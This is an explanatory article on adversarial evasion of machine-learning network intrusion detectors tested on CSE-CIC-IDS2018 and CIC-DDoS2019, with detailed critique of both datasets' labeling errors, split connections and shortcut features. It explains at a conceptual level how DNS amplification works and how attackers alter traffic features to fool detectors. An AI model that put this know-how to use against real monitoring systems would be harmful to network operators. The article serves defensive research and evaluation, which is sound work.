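# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning intrusion detectors tested on the CICIDS-2018 and DDoS-DNS-2019 datasets

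## What is a machine-learning intrusion detector, and what does it mean to attack one?

A network intrusion detector monitors traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when something looks malicious, such as repeated password guesses or a flood of packets meant to knock a server offline. A machine-learning intrusion detector makes this decision with a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort traffic into benign and malicious. Such classifiers can be more than 99% accurate on public test data, so researchers have turned to the harder test of whether an attacker can alter malicious traffic to make the classifier label it benign.

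Many of these tests use public data from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which papers often write as CICIDS-2018, holds benign traffic and several kinds of attack from a simulated enterprise network. CIC-DDoS2019 is a collection of distributed denial-of-service attacks, and DDoS-DNS-2019 is the part that contains DNS amplification.

The word "attack" has two meanings in this field. A network attack is the harmful activity, such as flooding a server with packets. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make the classifier misclassify that activity. Someone who floods a server and disguises the flood is doing both.

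### From packets to a decision

The first network detectors compared the contents of each packet with signatures (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2021). A signature is a pattern that a human expert has written down for a known attack, such as a string of characters that a particular worm always sends. Signatures raise few false alarms, but they miss attacks that nobody has described yet and become outdated as attackers change their methods, according to *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024). Reading every packet also takes a lot of computing power, and it fails once the traffic is encrypted.

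Anomaly detection models normal traffic and flags departures from it, which can catch new attacks but produces more false alarms. The classifiers that researchers train on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019 are usually supervised, meaning that they learn from examples of traffic correctly labeled as benign or malicious. The training procedure finds whatever boundary best separates the two sets of examples, so no expert writes the rule.

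Most of these classifiers take summaries of network traffic as input, rather than the packets themselves. In a typical installation, the router at the edge of the network forwards incoming traffic to the detector, where software first groups the packets into flows. A flow is all the packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection or time window, summarised as one record. "Forward" packets travel in the direction of the flow's first packet, and "backward" packets travel the other way. The software then computes flow features, which are numbers such as the flow's duration or mean packet size. For both datasets, CICFlowMeter did this, turning each flow into a record of about 80 features.

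Take a flow in which one machine sends 10 packets of 100 bytes, the other answers with 8 packets of 500 bytes, and the whole exchange lasts 2 seconds. Part of its record looks like this:

| Flow feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | | 2 seconds |
| Total packets | 10 + 8 | 18 |
| Forward bytes | 10 × 100 | 1,000 |
| Backward bytes | 8 × 500 | 4,000 |
| Total bytes | 1,000 + 4,000 | 5,000 |
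| Mean forward packet size | 1,000 / 10 | 100 bytes |
| Mean backward packet size | 4,000 / 8 | 500 bytes |
| Mean packet size | 5,000 / 18 | about 278 bytes |
| Bytes per second | 5,000 / 2 | 2,500 |
| Packets per second | 18 / 2 | 9 |

The record doesn't include the content of what the two machines sent each other, so the method still works on encrypted traffic and raises fewer privacy concerns. For the same reason, an attacker only has to change the traffic's outward characteristics to disguise it.

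The next step rescales the features, which come in very different units. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) uses min-max scaling for every feature. This method subtracts the feature's smallest value in the data and divides by its range, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. If durations run from 0 to 120 seconds, the example flow's 2 seconds become 2/120, or about 0.017. Standardisation, a common alternative, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The choice of method affects how to read results, because papers usually give the size of an alteration in scaled units. On the min-max duration scale above, a change of 0.1 is 12 seconds, which would make the example flow seven times as long.

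Finally, the classifier turns the scaled numbers into a score, and the detector raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. The classifier may be a neural network or a set of decision trees whose outputs are combined.

### DNS amplification, the network attack in DDoS-DNS-2019

A denial-of-service attack tries to make a network, service or website unavailable by overwhelming it with traffic or exploiting a weakness in it. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) gives a similar definition. DNS amplification uses other people's servers to overwhelm the victim with traffic.

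The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. The servers that answer these lookups are called resolvers, and an open resolver answers anyone on the internet. In DNS amplification, the attacker sends an open resolver a short query with the victim's address forged as the sender. DNS queries normally travel over UDP, a protocol with no opening handshake, so the resolver does not check that the sender is genuine. It sends its reply to the victim, and the reply can be many times longer than the query.

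If a 60-byte query draws a 3,000-byte reply, the amplification factor is 50. An attacker who sends 20 megabits of queries per second then directs a gigabit per second at the victim. Using many resolvers spreads the load and hides the source of the queries. The attacker chooses the query, the sending rate and the resolvers, but the resolvers generate the replies. If a detector near the victim analyzes those replies, the attacker controls its input only indirectly.

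### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the standard terminology of NIST, the US standards institute (2025), the altered input also resembles the original, for instance by some measure of distance. The idea comes from image recognition, where resemblance means that a human viewer notices nothing. Flow records have no such viewer, so a short distance guarantees much less, and a record very close to the original can still describe traffic that no longer harms anyone.

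An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained classifier so that it labels malicious traffic as benign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data before the classifier learns from it, by adding flows or switching labels. This requires some way to write to that data. Alatwi and Morisset (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* that an attacker with a few compromised devices could add traffic to the training data when a detector's owners retrain it on fresh traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues are more doubtful, because such an attacker cannot tell whether the planted traffic reached the training set. Only 12% of the 61 studies that Alatwi and Morisset reviewed dealt with poisoning.

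What an evasion attack can do depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. White-box attackers know the model's internals, including its structure and learned parameters, and can calculate which changes to a flow will lower the score the model gives it. Few outsiders would know this much about a detector on someone else's network. NIST still sees reason to study the white-box case because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face, and 60% of the studies in Alatwi and Morisset's review examined that case.

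Black-box attackers can at most send inputs and see outputs. The output may be a score, which shows whether a change helped slightly, or only the final decision. A transfer attack doesn't require the target's outputs. The attacker trains a substitute model and builds adversarial examples against it, which may also fool the target because different models often make the same mistakes. Alatawi tested this by building altered flows against one neural network and trying them on fourteen other models.

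Grey-box attacks cover a wide range between white-box and black-box, and papers disagree about where that range starts. Many call an attack black-box even though the attacker knows exactly which features the detector uses. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy reject that label. NIST likewise treats knowledge of the feature representation as a grey-box assumption. The objection seems right for flow data, where an attacker who knows the features knows what to change. Comparing two "black-box" results therefore requires first checking what each attacker knew.

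### Changing the numbers or changing the traffic

Feature space is the table of numbers the classifier takes as input, and problem space is the real traffic those numbers describe. Apruzzese and colleagues use flow duration to explain the difference, and the example flow shows its consequences.

Suppose the classifier tends to treat longer flows as benign. In feature space, a researcher changes the duration from 2 to 4 and leaves the other numbers alone. The record now describes 5,000 bytes in 4 seconds at 2,500 bytes per second, which is impossible, but the classifier does not check for consistency and may well accept it. In problem space, the attacker has to slow the exchange down until it lasts 4 seconds. CICFlowMeter then automatically computes the matching rates, 1,250 bytes and 4.5 packets per second, and these lower rates might push the score back up.

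An outsider can send packets but cannot edit the table of features. To carry out a feature-space attack literally, an intruder would have to take over the component that turns traffic into features, and anyone with that much control of the detector has easier options. elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, defend testing in feature space by arguing that every change to real traffic ends up as a change to the features, so a feature-space test also covers the problem space. The argument holds in only one direction, because many feature records correspond to no traffic that anyone could send. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), work by Pierazzi and colleagues on the constraints that real objects impose explains why success rates in feature space systematically overestimate those for realisable adversarial examples, meaning examples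 that some real, still harmful traffic would produce. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treat their feature-space results as evidence of a weakness in the model and do not claim that each altered record could exist as traffic.

Most studies on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019 concern evasion in feature space. elShehaby and Matrawy note in their 2026 review that the same is true of most adversarial research on network detectors. The survey by Apruzzese and colleagues, which covers work up to March 2021, includes a 2019 attack on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 by Kuppa and colleagues. That attack sent the detector hundreds of queries and also altered features rather than packets.

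### What the reported numbers measure

All the usual measures are calculated from four counts. True positives (TP) are malicious flows that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are malicious flows that it misses. False positives (FP) are benign flows that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are benign flows that it does not flag.

- Accuracy is the share of all flows that the detector gets right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).
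- Recall is the share of malicious flows that it flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that it flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- The attack success rate is the share of malicious flows, among those that the detector flagged before alteration, that pass as benign after it.

Any claim that a detector is robust should be reported with its false-positive rate. A detector that flags all traffic has perfect recall and cannot be evaded, but it is useless. Even a rate of 1% is high on a busy network, where a million benign flows a day would produce 10,000 false alarms.

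Accuracy and attack success rate are easy to confuse, because both get worse for the defender when an attack works. Imagine a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and an adversarial attack that gets half of the detected malicious flows through. Here is the same attack on two test sets of 1,000 flows each:

| | 900 benign, 100 malicious | 500 benign, 500 malicious |
|---|---|---|
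| Malicious flows flagged before the attack | 90 | 450 |
| Malicious flows flagged after the attack | 45 | 225 |
| False positives | 9 | 5 |
| Accuracy before | 98.1% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy after | 93.6% | 72.0% |
| Fall in accuracy | 4.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 50% |

The attack is equally effective in both columns, but accuracy falls five times as much in the right-hand one. If the benign flows are unchanged, the fall in accuracy equals the attack success rate times the original recall times the share of malicious flows in the test set. That share depends on how the researcher built the test set, not on the attack.

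Definitions of the attack success rate also differ. Alatawi divides by all altered flows, including those the detector would have missed anyway. In the left-hand column, this adds the 10 malicious flows that got through before any alteration. If they still get through, the rate becomes 55 out of 100 rather than 45 out of 90.

In the same study, balanced accuracy understates the effect of the attack. Across the fifteen models, mean recall fell from 0.87 to 0.67, while balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true-negative rate, fell only from 0.89 to 0.79. The true-negative rate could not change because the attack did not alter benign flows. The drop in recall also understates the effect on altered flows, because the test set included unaltered malicious flows too.

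In a more drastic case from 2025, elShehaby and Matrawy trained neural networks on 78 standardised features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and attacked them in feature space with full knowledge of the model. Before the attack, their deepest network had a recall and an accuracy of 0.999. At the strongest attack setting, it missed every malicious flow, so its recall was 0.000. Its accuracy was still 0.800 because about four in five test flows were benign.

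## What do the two datasets contain?

Both datasets go by several names. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is often shortened to CICIDS-2018, and *XION* (2026) uses CIC-IDS-2018. "CSE" stands for the Communications Security Establishment, a Canadian government intelligence agency that worked on the dataset with the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, which is part of the University of New Brunswick (UNB). CIC-IDS2017 is an older and smaller dataset from the same institute.

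DDoS-DNS-2019 is an informal name. In the data, the DNS amplification flows are labeled DrDoS_DNS (*Detection of DDoS Attacks in Software Defined Networking Using Machine Learning Models*, 2023), where DrDoS stands for distributed reflective denial of service. A paper that credits these flows to "KDD" has the wrong source, since that name refers to KDD Cup 99, which *A Survey for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) traces to data from a 1998 intrusion detection challenge. "CIC-IDS2019" is most likely a mistake for CIC-DDoS2019, because UNB's announcement of the new data, *cybersecurity research project releases new dataset* (2019), mentions intrusion datasets from 2017 and 2018 but no other from 2019.

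### CSE-CIC-IDS2018: a simulated company

According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, the researchers built a company network on Amazon's cloud platform, with 30 servers and 420 machines in five departments. They used another 50 machines to attack it. The IT department ran Ubuntu, and the other departments ran versions of Windows.

The attacks targeted only a small part of this network. The institute's schedule lists 17 distinct attacking machines and 14 direct victims. All the attacks from 14 to 23 February were against two servers, and the other victims were two infiltrated machines and ten machines in a botnet.

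The benign traffic is synthetic. The researchers built "B-profiles" that model how a group of people used a network, including packet sizes, the number of packets per flow and the timing of requests. A program or a human operator could then generate similar traffic from these profiles. They cover web browsing, email, remote login and file transfer, and most of the traffic is HTTP or HTTPS. "M-profiles" describe attack scenarios precisely enough for a person or a program to carry them out.

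The attacks ran on ten days between 14 February and 2 March 2018. The times below are from the institute's schedule, and most of the flow counts are from *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020).

| Attack | Date and time | Flows |
|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 14 Feb, 10:32–12:09 | – |
| SSH password guessing | 14 Feb, 14:01–15:31 | – |
| DoS GoldenEye | 15 Feb, 9:26–10:09 | 41,508 |
| DoS Slowloris | 15 Feb, 10:59–11:40 | 10,990 |
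| DoS SlowHTTPTest | 16 Feb, 10:12–11:08 | 139,890 |
| DoS Hulk | 16 Feb, 13:45–14:19 | 461,912 |
| DDoS LOIC-HTTP | 20 Feb, 10:12–11:17 | 576,191 |
| DDoS LOIC-UDP | 20 Feb, 13:13–13:32; 21 Feb, 10:09–10:43 | 1,730 |
| DDoS HOIC | 21 Feb, 14:05–15:05 | 686,012 |
| Web password guessing | 22 Feb, 10:17–11:24; 23 Feb, 10:03–11:03 | – |
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | 22 Feb, 13:50–14:29; 23 Feb, 13:00–14:10 | 230 |
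| SQL injection | 22 Feb, 16:15–16:29; 23 Feb, 15:05–15:18 | – |
| Infiltration | 28 Feb, 10:50–12:05 and 13:42–14:40; 1 Mar, 9:57–10:55 and 14:00–15:37 | – |
| Botnet | 2 Mar, 10:11–11:34 and 14:24–15:55 | 286,191 |
| All attacks | | 2,748,235 |

The five attacks without a figure of their own account for the remaining 543,581 flows.

Most of the denial-of-service labels are names of tools. GoldenEye and Hulk flood a web server with requests from one machine, while Slowloris and SlowHTTPTest tie it up by holding many unfinished requests open. LOIC and HOIC, the Low and High Orbit Ion Cannon, flood a target from several machines. In the infiltration scenario, a malicious document opens a backdoor on an employee's computer, which then scans the internal network. In the botnet scenario, the attacker infects Windows machines and requests a screenshot from each every 400 seconds.

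Flow counts are a poor guide to the volume of an attack. LOIC-UDP ran for 53 minutes and produced 1,730 flows, while HOIC ran for an hour and produced 686,012. This is probably because CICFlowMeter normally ends a TCP flow when the connection closes, so each web request can become a separate record. UDP has no closing step, so a UDP flow ends only after a timeout, and a long flood between the same two ports can become a single record.

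*NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) counts 16,232,943 flows in the whole dataset, of which 13,484,708 (83.07%) are benign. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* reports the same number of attack flows but 14,097,779 benign ones. Either figure gives roughly five benign flows for every attack flow. The attack types are much less evenly balanced. HOIC, LOIC-HTTP and Hulk make up 63% of the attack flows, so an average success rate over all attack flows mostly reflects these three floods, and XSS, with only 230 flows, hardly affects it.

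The documentation is inconsistent about Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that lets an outsider read a server's memory. The institute includes it among seven attack scenarios, explains how the researchers set up a vulnerable server, and says the attack lasted one day, but the dated schedule has no Heartbleed entry. The schedule names 14 distinct attacks, the same number of attack types as in *Deep Neural Mobile Networking*, so Heartbleed is almost certainly missing from the labeled flows. Papers still repeat the institute's list of seven categories. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) also lists seven, but it leaves out Heartbleed and counts SQL injection separately from the other web attacks.

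### How a flow gets its label and features

The institute labeled flows as malicious by matching each flow's time, source and destination addresses, ports and protocol against the attack schedule, without inspecting the flows individually. FKIE-CAD, a German cybersecurity research group that catalogues datasets, considers this step poorly documented.

FKIE-CAD reproduces some records from the 1 March file that show the effect of the rule. Infiltration started at 9:57 that morning. A remote-desktop flow timestamped 09:56:59 is labelled "Benign", and another timestamped 09:57:00 is labelled "Infilteration", a misspelling used throughout the file. A third record, also from 09:57:00, has the infiltration label too, although nothing in its values looks hostile. It is a DNS lookup with one 46-byte query and one 62-byte reply, completed in 303 microseconds. The label depends on which machines were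 communicating and when, so a mistake in the schedule or the address list produces wrong labels.

Sources give different numbers of features. The institute gives 80, 83 and "more than 80", *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* gives 75, and *XION* gives 79. Much of the difference comes from which columns are counted. The 80 columns in the file for 1 March are a timestamp, a label, the destination port, the protocol and 76 flow statistics. Counting the port and protocol as features gives 78, the number elShehaby and Matrawy used in their test of neural networks.

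CIC-DDoS2019 has the same 76 statistics under slightly different names. Its files have 88 columns because they add both machines' addresses, both ports, a flow identifier and a few extra fields, one of which duplicates another column. *Evaluating Deep Learning-based NIDS in Adversarial Settings*, by the institute's researchers Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani, removed the addresses, ports, protocol and timestamp and used 76 features for training. The paper groups them into 24 features that describe forward packets, 22 that describe backward packets and 15 that describe the duration, rate and timing of the whole flow. The other 15 are mostly packet-length statistics and counts of TCP flags, the markers that open, acknowledge and close a connection.

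The 76 numbers are highly redundant. In every record that FKIE-CAD reproduces, for example, the average forward segment size equals the mean forward packet length. UDP flows have even less variety, because their TCP flag counts stay at 0 and their two TCP window sizes hold the placeholder −1. If a flow's packets all share the same timestamp, its duration is 0, and dividing by it to calculate the flow's rates produces "Infinity". Researchers have to remove or replace such values before training a classifier, and they don't all do it the same way.

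The copy of the dataset can also matter. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* warns that the versions on Kaggle, a data-sharing website, have been cleaned to different degrees, and recommends the institute's own release. The institute's release has faults too. For example, *NetSentry* (2022) replaced that release's FTP password-guessing traffic because it contained only packets that open or reset connections.

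### CIC-DDoS2019: floods against a small network

The second dataset has a narrower purpose and a much smaller network. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *DDoS evaluation dataset (CIC-DDoS2019)* lists one Ubuntu web server, a firewall and four Windows PCs. The attacks came from a separate network, which belonged to an outside company, according to *Network datasets*, an independent guide to public traffic captures. The researchers again used B-profiles for benign traffic, this time modeling 25 users.

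The institute divides the attacks into two families. Reflection attacks direct other servers' replies at the victim. They include DNS amplification and attacks that misuse services for setting clocks (NTP), looking up directories (LDAP), querying databases (MSSQL), sharing files and printers (NetBIOS), managing devices (SNMP), discovering devices (SSDP), transferring files (TFTP) and locating other services (PortMap). Exploitation attacks are floods that use up the target's resources. A SYN flood sends repeated requests to open a connection, and a UDP flood sends packets to random ports. UDP-Lag disrupts a connection and is used mostly by online gamers to slow down their opponents. The dataset also contains fewer than 400 records of a web attack, WebDDoS.

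Attack records far outnumber benign ones, the reverse of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. *AI-Powered Hybrid Intrusion Detection Framework for Cloud Security Using Novel Metaheuristic Optimization* (2026) reports 50,006,249 attack records and 56,863 benign ones, so about one record in 900 is benign. A detector that flagged every record as an attack would be 99.89% accurate on this data.

These totals probably cover only one of the two capture days. *A Flow is a Stream of Packets* (2024) mentions more than 100,000 benign flows over both days, and *Detection of DDoS Attacks in Software Defined Networking Using Machine Learning Models* used 113,828. If 113,828 includes every benign record, each day has about 57,000. The published counts contradict the entry for the dataset in FKIE-CAD's *cic ddos*, which says the dataset has no benign flows.

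TFTP alone accounts for 20,043,067 of the flows counted in *A Flow is a Stream of Packets*, and nearly half of those consist of two packets sent 0.017 milliseconds apart on average. A random sample of the dataset would therefore contain many very short, nearly identical attack flows. Researchers usually rebalance the classes, but they do it in different ways, so their accuracy figures are not comparable. *Detection of DDoS Attacks in Software Defined Networking Using Machine Learning Models* took equal numbers from twelve classes, which made benign traffic one-twelfth of the data. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) reduced attacks to 30% of the training data but kept the original mix for testing.

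### The DNS flows

The DNS amplification attack ran once, from 10:52 to 11:05 local time. The institute's dataset page gives no separate flow count for it. Sharafaldin, Lashkari, Hakak and Ghorbani (2019) introduced the dataset and ranked the most useful features for detecting each type of attack.

FKIE-CAD reproduces six PortMap records that illustrate how a reflection attack appears in this format. In a typical record, two 229-byte packets reach the web server one microsecond apart, and the server sends nothing back. CICFlowMeter therefore calculates a rate of 458 million bytes per second. Five of the six records contain exactly 458 bytes. DNS replies have other sizes, but DNS amplification also sends unrequested UDP packets in one direction, so its records should have the same general form. Packet sizes, timing and rates would carry nearly all the information about the attack, since the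 TCP features are constant and the backward features are mostly zero.

All six records also have the same source address. In DNS amplification on the open internet, the replies would come from many resolvers. A classifier given the source address would need to learn only that one address, which is a good reason to leave the source address out of the inputs, as Mohammadian and colleagues did.

### Which day came first?

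The institute lists 12 attacks for the training day of CIC-DDoS2019 and seven for the testing day, though FKIE-CAD counts only six for the latter. DNS amplification took place only on the training day. The sources also give conflicting dates and orders for the two days.

IEEE DataPort's *DDoS Attack Dataset* lists the training day as 12 January 2018 and the testing day as 11 March 2018. *Network datasets* attributes the same two dates, without the year, to the original paper but rejects them based on the capture files, whose names begin with "SAT-01-12-2018" and "SAT-03-11-2018" and whose packets have timestamps from 1 December and 3 November 2018. Someone evidently read the day as the month. The "SAT" in the file names supports this explanation, because 1 December and 3 November 2018 were both Saturdays, while 12 January was a Friday and 11 March a Sunday.

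The testing day therefore came four weeks before the training day, which is why the institute's attack schedule calls the testing day the "First Day". But the institute's list of machines uses "first day" for the training day. The PortMap records show this, because PortMap ran only on the testing day and its packets went to 192.168.50.4, the address the list gives for the web server on the "second day".

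Other authors have inherited the confusion. Moreira, Tojeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Técnicas de Ensemble Learning para Sistema de Detecção de Intrusão*, call the training day the first. *A new method for flow-based network intrusion detection* (2019) calls the testing day the first but dates it January 2019. *Network datasets* has the correct dates and attacks but swaps the names "training" and "testing". The only safe way to identify a day is by its attacks or its real date:

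| | Training day | Testing day |
|---|---|---|
| Real date | 1 December 2018 | 3 November 2018 |
| Name in the institute's attack schedule | Second Day | First Day |
| Attacks | NTP, DNS, LDAP, MSSQL, NetBIOS, SNMP, SSDP, UDP, UDP-Lag, WebDDoS, SYN, TFTP | PortMap, NetBIOS, LDAP, MSSQL, UDP, UDP-Lag, SYN |
| DNS amplification | 10:52–11:05 | None |
| Packets captured | 250,783,287 | 61,407,883 |
| Web server's address | 192.168.50.1 | 192.168.50.4 |

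The scheduled times are approximate. PortMap was due to end at 9:51, but the PortMap records that FKIE-CAD reproduces have timestamps just after 10:01, when NetBIOS was scheduled to be running.

### Splitting the data into training and test sets

Lashkari, who helped create CIC-DDoS2019, presented its separate training and testing days as an advantage in the UNB announcement. They are an advantage for the six attacks that ran on both days, because a detector trained on one day's LDAP or SYN flood can be tested on a new run of the same attack. DNS amplification ran only on the training day. A detector trained on the DNS flows can be tested on the testing day's benign traffic, which gives a fair measure of false alarms on another day, and on other reflection attacks. But this dataset cannot be used to measure the detector's recall on a new DNS amplification attack.

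A study of DNS amplification alone must therefore take its training and test flows from the same 13 minutes. The usual random split puts flows from the same second of the same flood in both the training and test sets. If those flows are as alike as the PortMap records, the test measures little more than whether the classifier has memorized its training data. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 datasets, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) warn that splits that ignore time can inflate results. A researcher could avoid mixing neighboring flows by training on the first nine minutes and testing on the last four, but the attacker, target and network would still be the same.

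CSE-CIC-IDS2018 comes in daily files with no official split into training and test sets, so each researcher has to choose one. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that this makes results hard to compare, since every method trains and tests on different flows. Splitting by day works for only five of the 14 attacks: LOIC-UDP, infiltration and the three web attacks, each of which ran on two consecutive days. The other nine each ran on a single day, so splitting by day leaves them out of either the training set or the test set.

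The same problem affects adversarial tests. When the data are split randomly, the attack success rate measures how easily altered flows fool a classifier trained on very similar flows. The rate could be higher or lower for a new run of the same network attack, because its flows could be positioned differently relative to the classifier's decision boundary.

| | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-DDoS2019 |
|---|---|---|
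| Purpose | Testing detectors on many kinds of intrusion | Testing detectors of distributed denial-of-service attacks |
| Victim network | 420 machines and 30 servers | 4 PCs, a web server and a firewall |
| Capture | 10 attack days, February–March 2018 | 2 days, November and December 2018 |
| Size | About 16.2 million flows; 220 GB compressed | More than 50 million flows; 24.4 GB compressed |
| Class balance | 83% benign | About 0.1% benign |
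| Format | Packet captures, system logs and daily files of flow features | Packet captures, system logs and files of flow features for each attack |
| Attack tools | Patator, GoldenEye, Hulk, Slowloris, SlowHTTPTest, LOIC, HOIC, Ares, Zeus and others | Not named on the institute's dataset page |
| Official split | None | Training day and testing day, with DNS only in training |

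## What is wrong with the data, and how does it distort attack results?

A careful split does not correct errors in the flows themselves. Researchers who re-examined the institute's packet captures found errors at every stage: running the attacks, grouping packets into flows, calculating features and labeling. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) audited CIC-IDS2017, the older dataset. The findings are relevant to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 because the institute built it with the same tool, and a preliminary check found errors in its flows too. Liu, Engelen and colleagues then reviewed both datasets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) and found many more errors, which they consider serious enough to call numerous published results into question.

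### Attacks that failed

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2018* describes the FTP attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 as password guessing with the tool Patator against an Ubuntu web server. But Flood, Engelen and colleagues found in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (2024) that the attack targeted a closed port. A computer normally answers the opening packet (SYN) to a closed port with a reset (RST), which refuses the connection, so the attacker never got to try a password. This explains why *NetSentry* found only packets that open or reset connections in this traffic. Part of the SSH password guessing also went to a closed port, and the cross-site scripting attacks targeted a secure service.

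SlowHTTPTest probably failed as well. Its unfinished web requests should look nothing like FTP password guessing. But when Flood and colleagues compared each SlowHTTPTest flow with its four nearest neighbors in the data, 56% of the flows had mostly neighbors labeled as FTP password guessing. The simplest explanation is that both classes consist largely of refused connections, although the closed-port finding covers only the FTP attack and part of the SSH attack.

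CIC-IDS2017 has similar problems. Its version of the flooding tool Hulk wrongly requests that the server close each connection instead of keeping it open, which Engelen and colleagues say makes the attack ineffective. In the botnet traffic, the controlling machine rejected two out of three connections from infected computers.

The labels don't mark failed attacks as failures. This is a problem even though a detector can reasonably flag such attacks, since repeated refused connections are suspicious. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used these and similar datasets, and none mentioned that some of the attacks had failed.

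### Connections cut in two

Each side of a TCP connection sends a packet with the FIN flag when it has finished sending data, and the connection ends once both sides have done so. But CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The packets that followed, usually an acknowledgment and the other side's FIN, became a second flow with the same label as the first. Engelen and colleagues call these leftover flows "TCP appendices" and found that they made up 25.9% of all flows in CIC-IDS2017 and about half in several attack classes. Rejoining the connections, for example, reduced the number of FTP password-guessing flows from 7,934 to 3,984.

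An appendix contains nothing harmful, but a classifier can still learn to recognize it. A random forest distinguished the appendices of different attacks mainly by forward header length, number of forward packets, minimum forward segment size and initial forward window size. These values depend on the attack tool's settings and are unrelated to the harm it does. In some classes, the model recognized appendices more reliably than the attack flows.

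The tool did not treat a reset as the end of a connection, and when an appendix timed out, it sometimes swapped the source and destination of the next flow. Because the labels depend on direction, these swaps caused some attack flows to be mislabelled as benign.

The captures also have faults. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2023) reports packets out of order, duplicated packets and attacks without an attack label. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the folder for 2 March contains a stray file with traffic from the day before. Liu and colleagues tell users to delete it because it produces duplicate flows.

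### Features that reveal how the data were made

A shortcut feature separates the classes because of how researchers made the dataset rather than how the attack behaves. Addresses are an obvious example. Engelen and colleagues recommend removing them before training, along with the source port, flow identifier and timestamp. They consider it debatable whether to remove the destination port.

The timestamp is especially revealing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 because each attack ran in a short, known period. Someone who knows the schedule could label much of the data from the time alone. That makes the timestamp a shortcut in this dataset, though it might be a legitimate clue in a network where traffic follows a daily or weekly pattern.

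Even without identifiers, the data contains subtler shortcuts. One is the initial forward window size, which a machine sends at the start of a TCP connection to tell the other side how much data it can accept. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this feature alone separates Hulk from benign traffic almost perfectly. When Flood and colleagues trained a random forest on the same feature in CIC-IDS2017, it identified no Hulk flows. If the window size reflected how Hulk works, it should have helped in both datasets.

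### Labels that follow the schedule

The institute's labels are only as accurate as its attack schedule. Engelen and colleagues had to adjust the published attack times to reproduce the CIC-IDS2017 labels. For CSE-CIC-IDS2018, York University's *Large-Scale Intrusion Detection Dataset (BCCC-CSE-CIC-IDS2018)* reports inconsistent labels, particularly for denial-of-service attacks.

Infiltration is the worst-labeled class in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Flood and colleagues report that whole stages of the attack are labeled benign, while the infiltration class contains duplicates of benign flows. Nearly a third of its flows went to ports that background services use, including the DNS port, so the harmless-looking DNS lookup from 1 March labeled as infiltration is unlikely to be an isolated mistake. In *Castles Built on Sand* (2023), D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues report that the class also includes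 the download of the malicious file from Dropbox, which greatly increases the number of flows.

These labeling errors directly affect adversarial tests. A classifier trained on malicious flows labeled as benign is already learning to let attacks through. If a benign flow is labeled as infiltration, a change counted as "evasion" may only have led the detector to classify the flow correctly.

### Corrected releases and how the scores changed

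Engelen and colleagues repaired CICFlowMeter and rebuilt CIC-IDS2017 from the original packets. They first rejoined the split connections, then added the label "attempted" for attack flows in which the attacker sent no data. They did not relabel port scans, because a scan works without sending data.

They trained a random forest on 75% of each version and tested it on the rest, counting attempted attacks as benign. The scores below are F1 scores, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of flagged flows that are malicious, TP / (TP + FP).

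| Attack in CIC-IDS2017 | Flows in original | After rejoining connections | After removing attempts | F1 on original | F1 on final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,984 | 3,973 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DoS SlowHTTPTest | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
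| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

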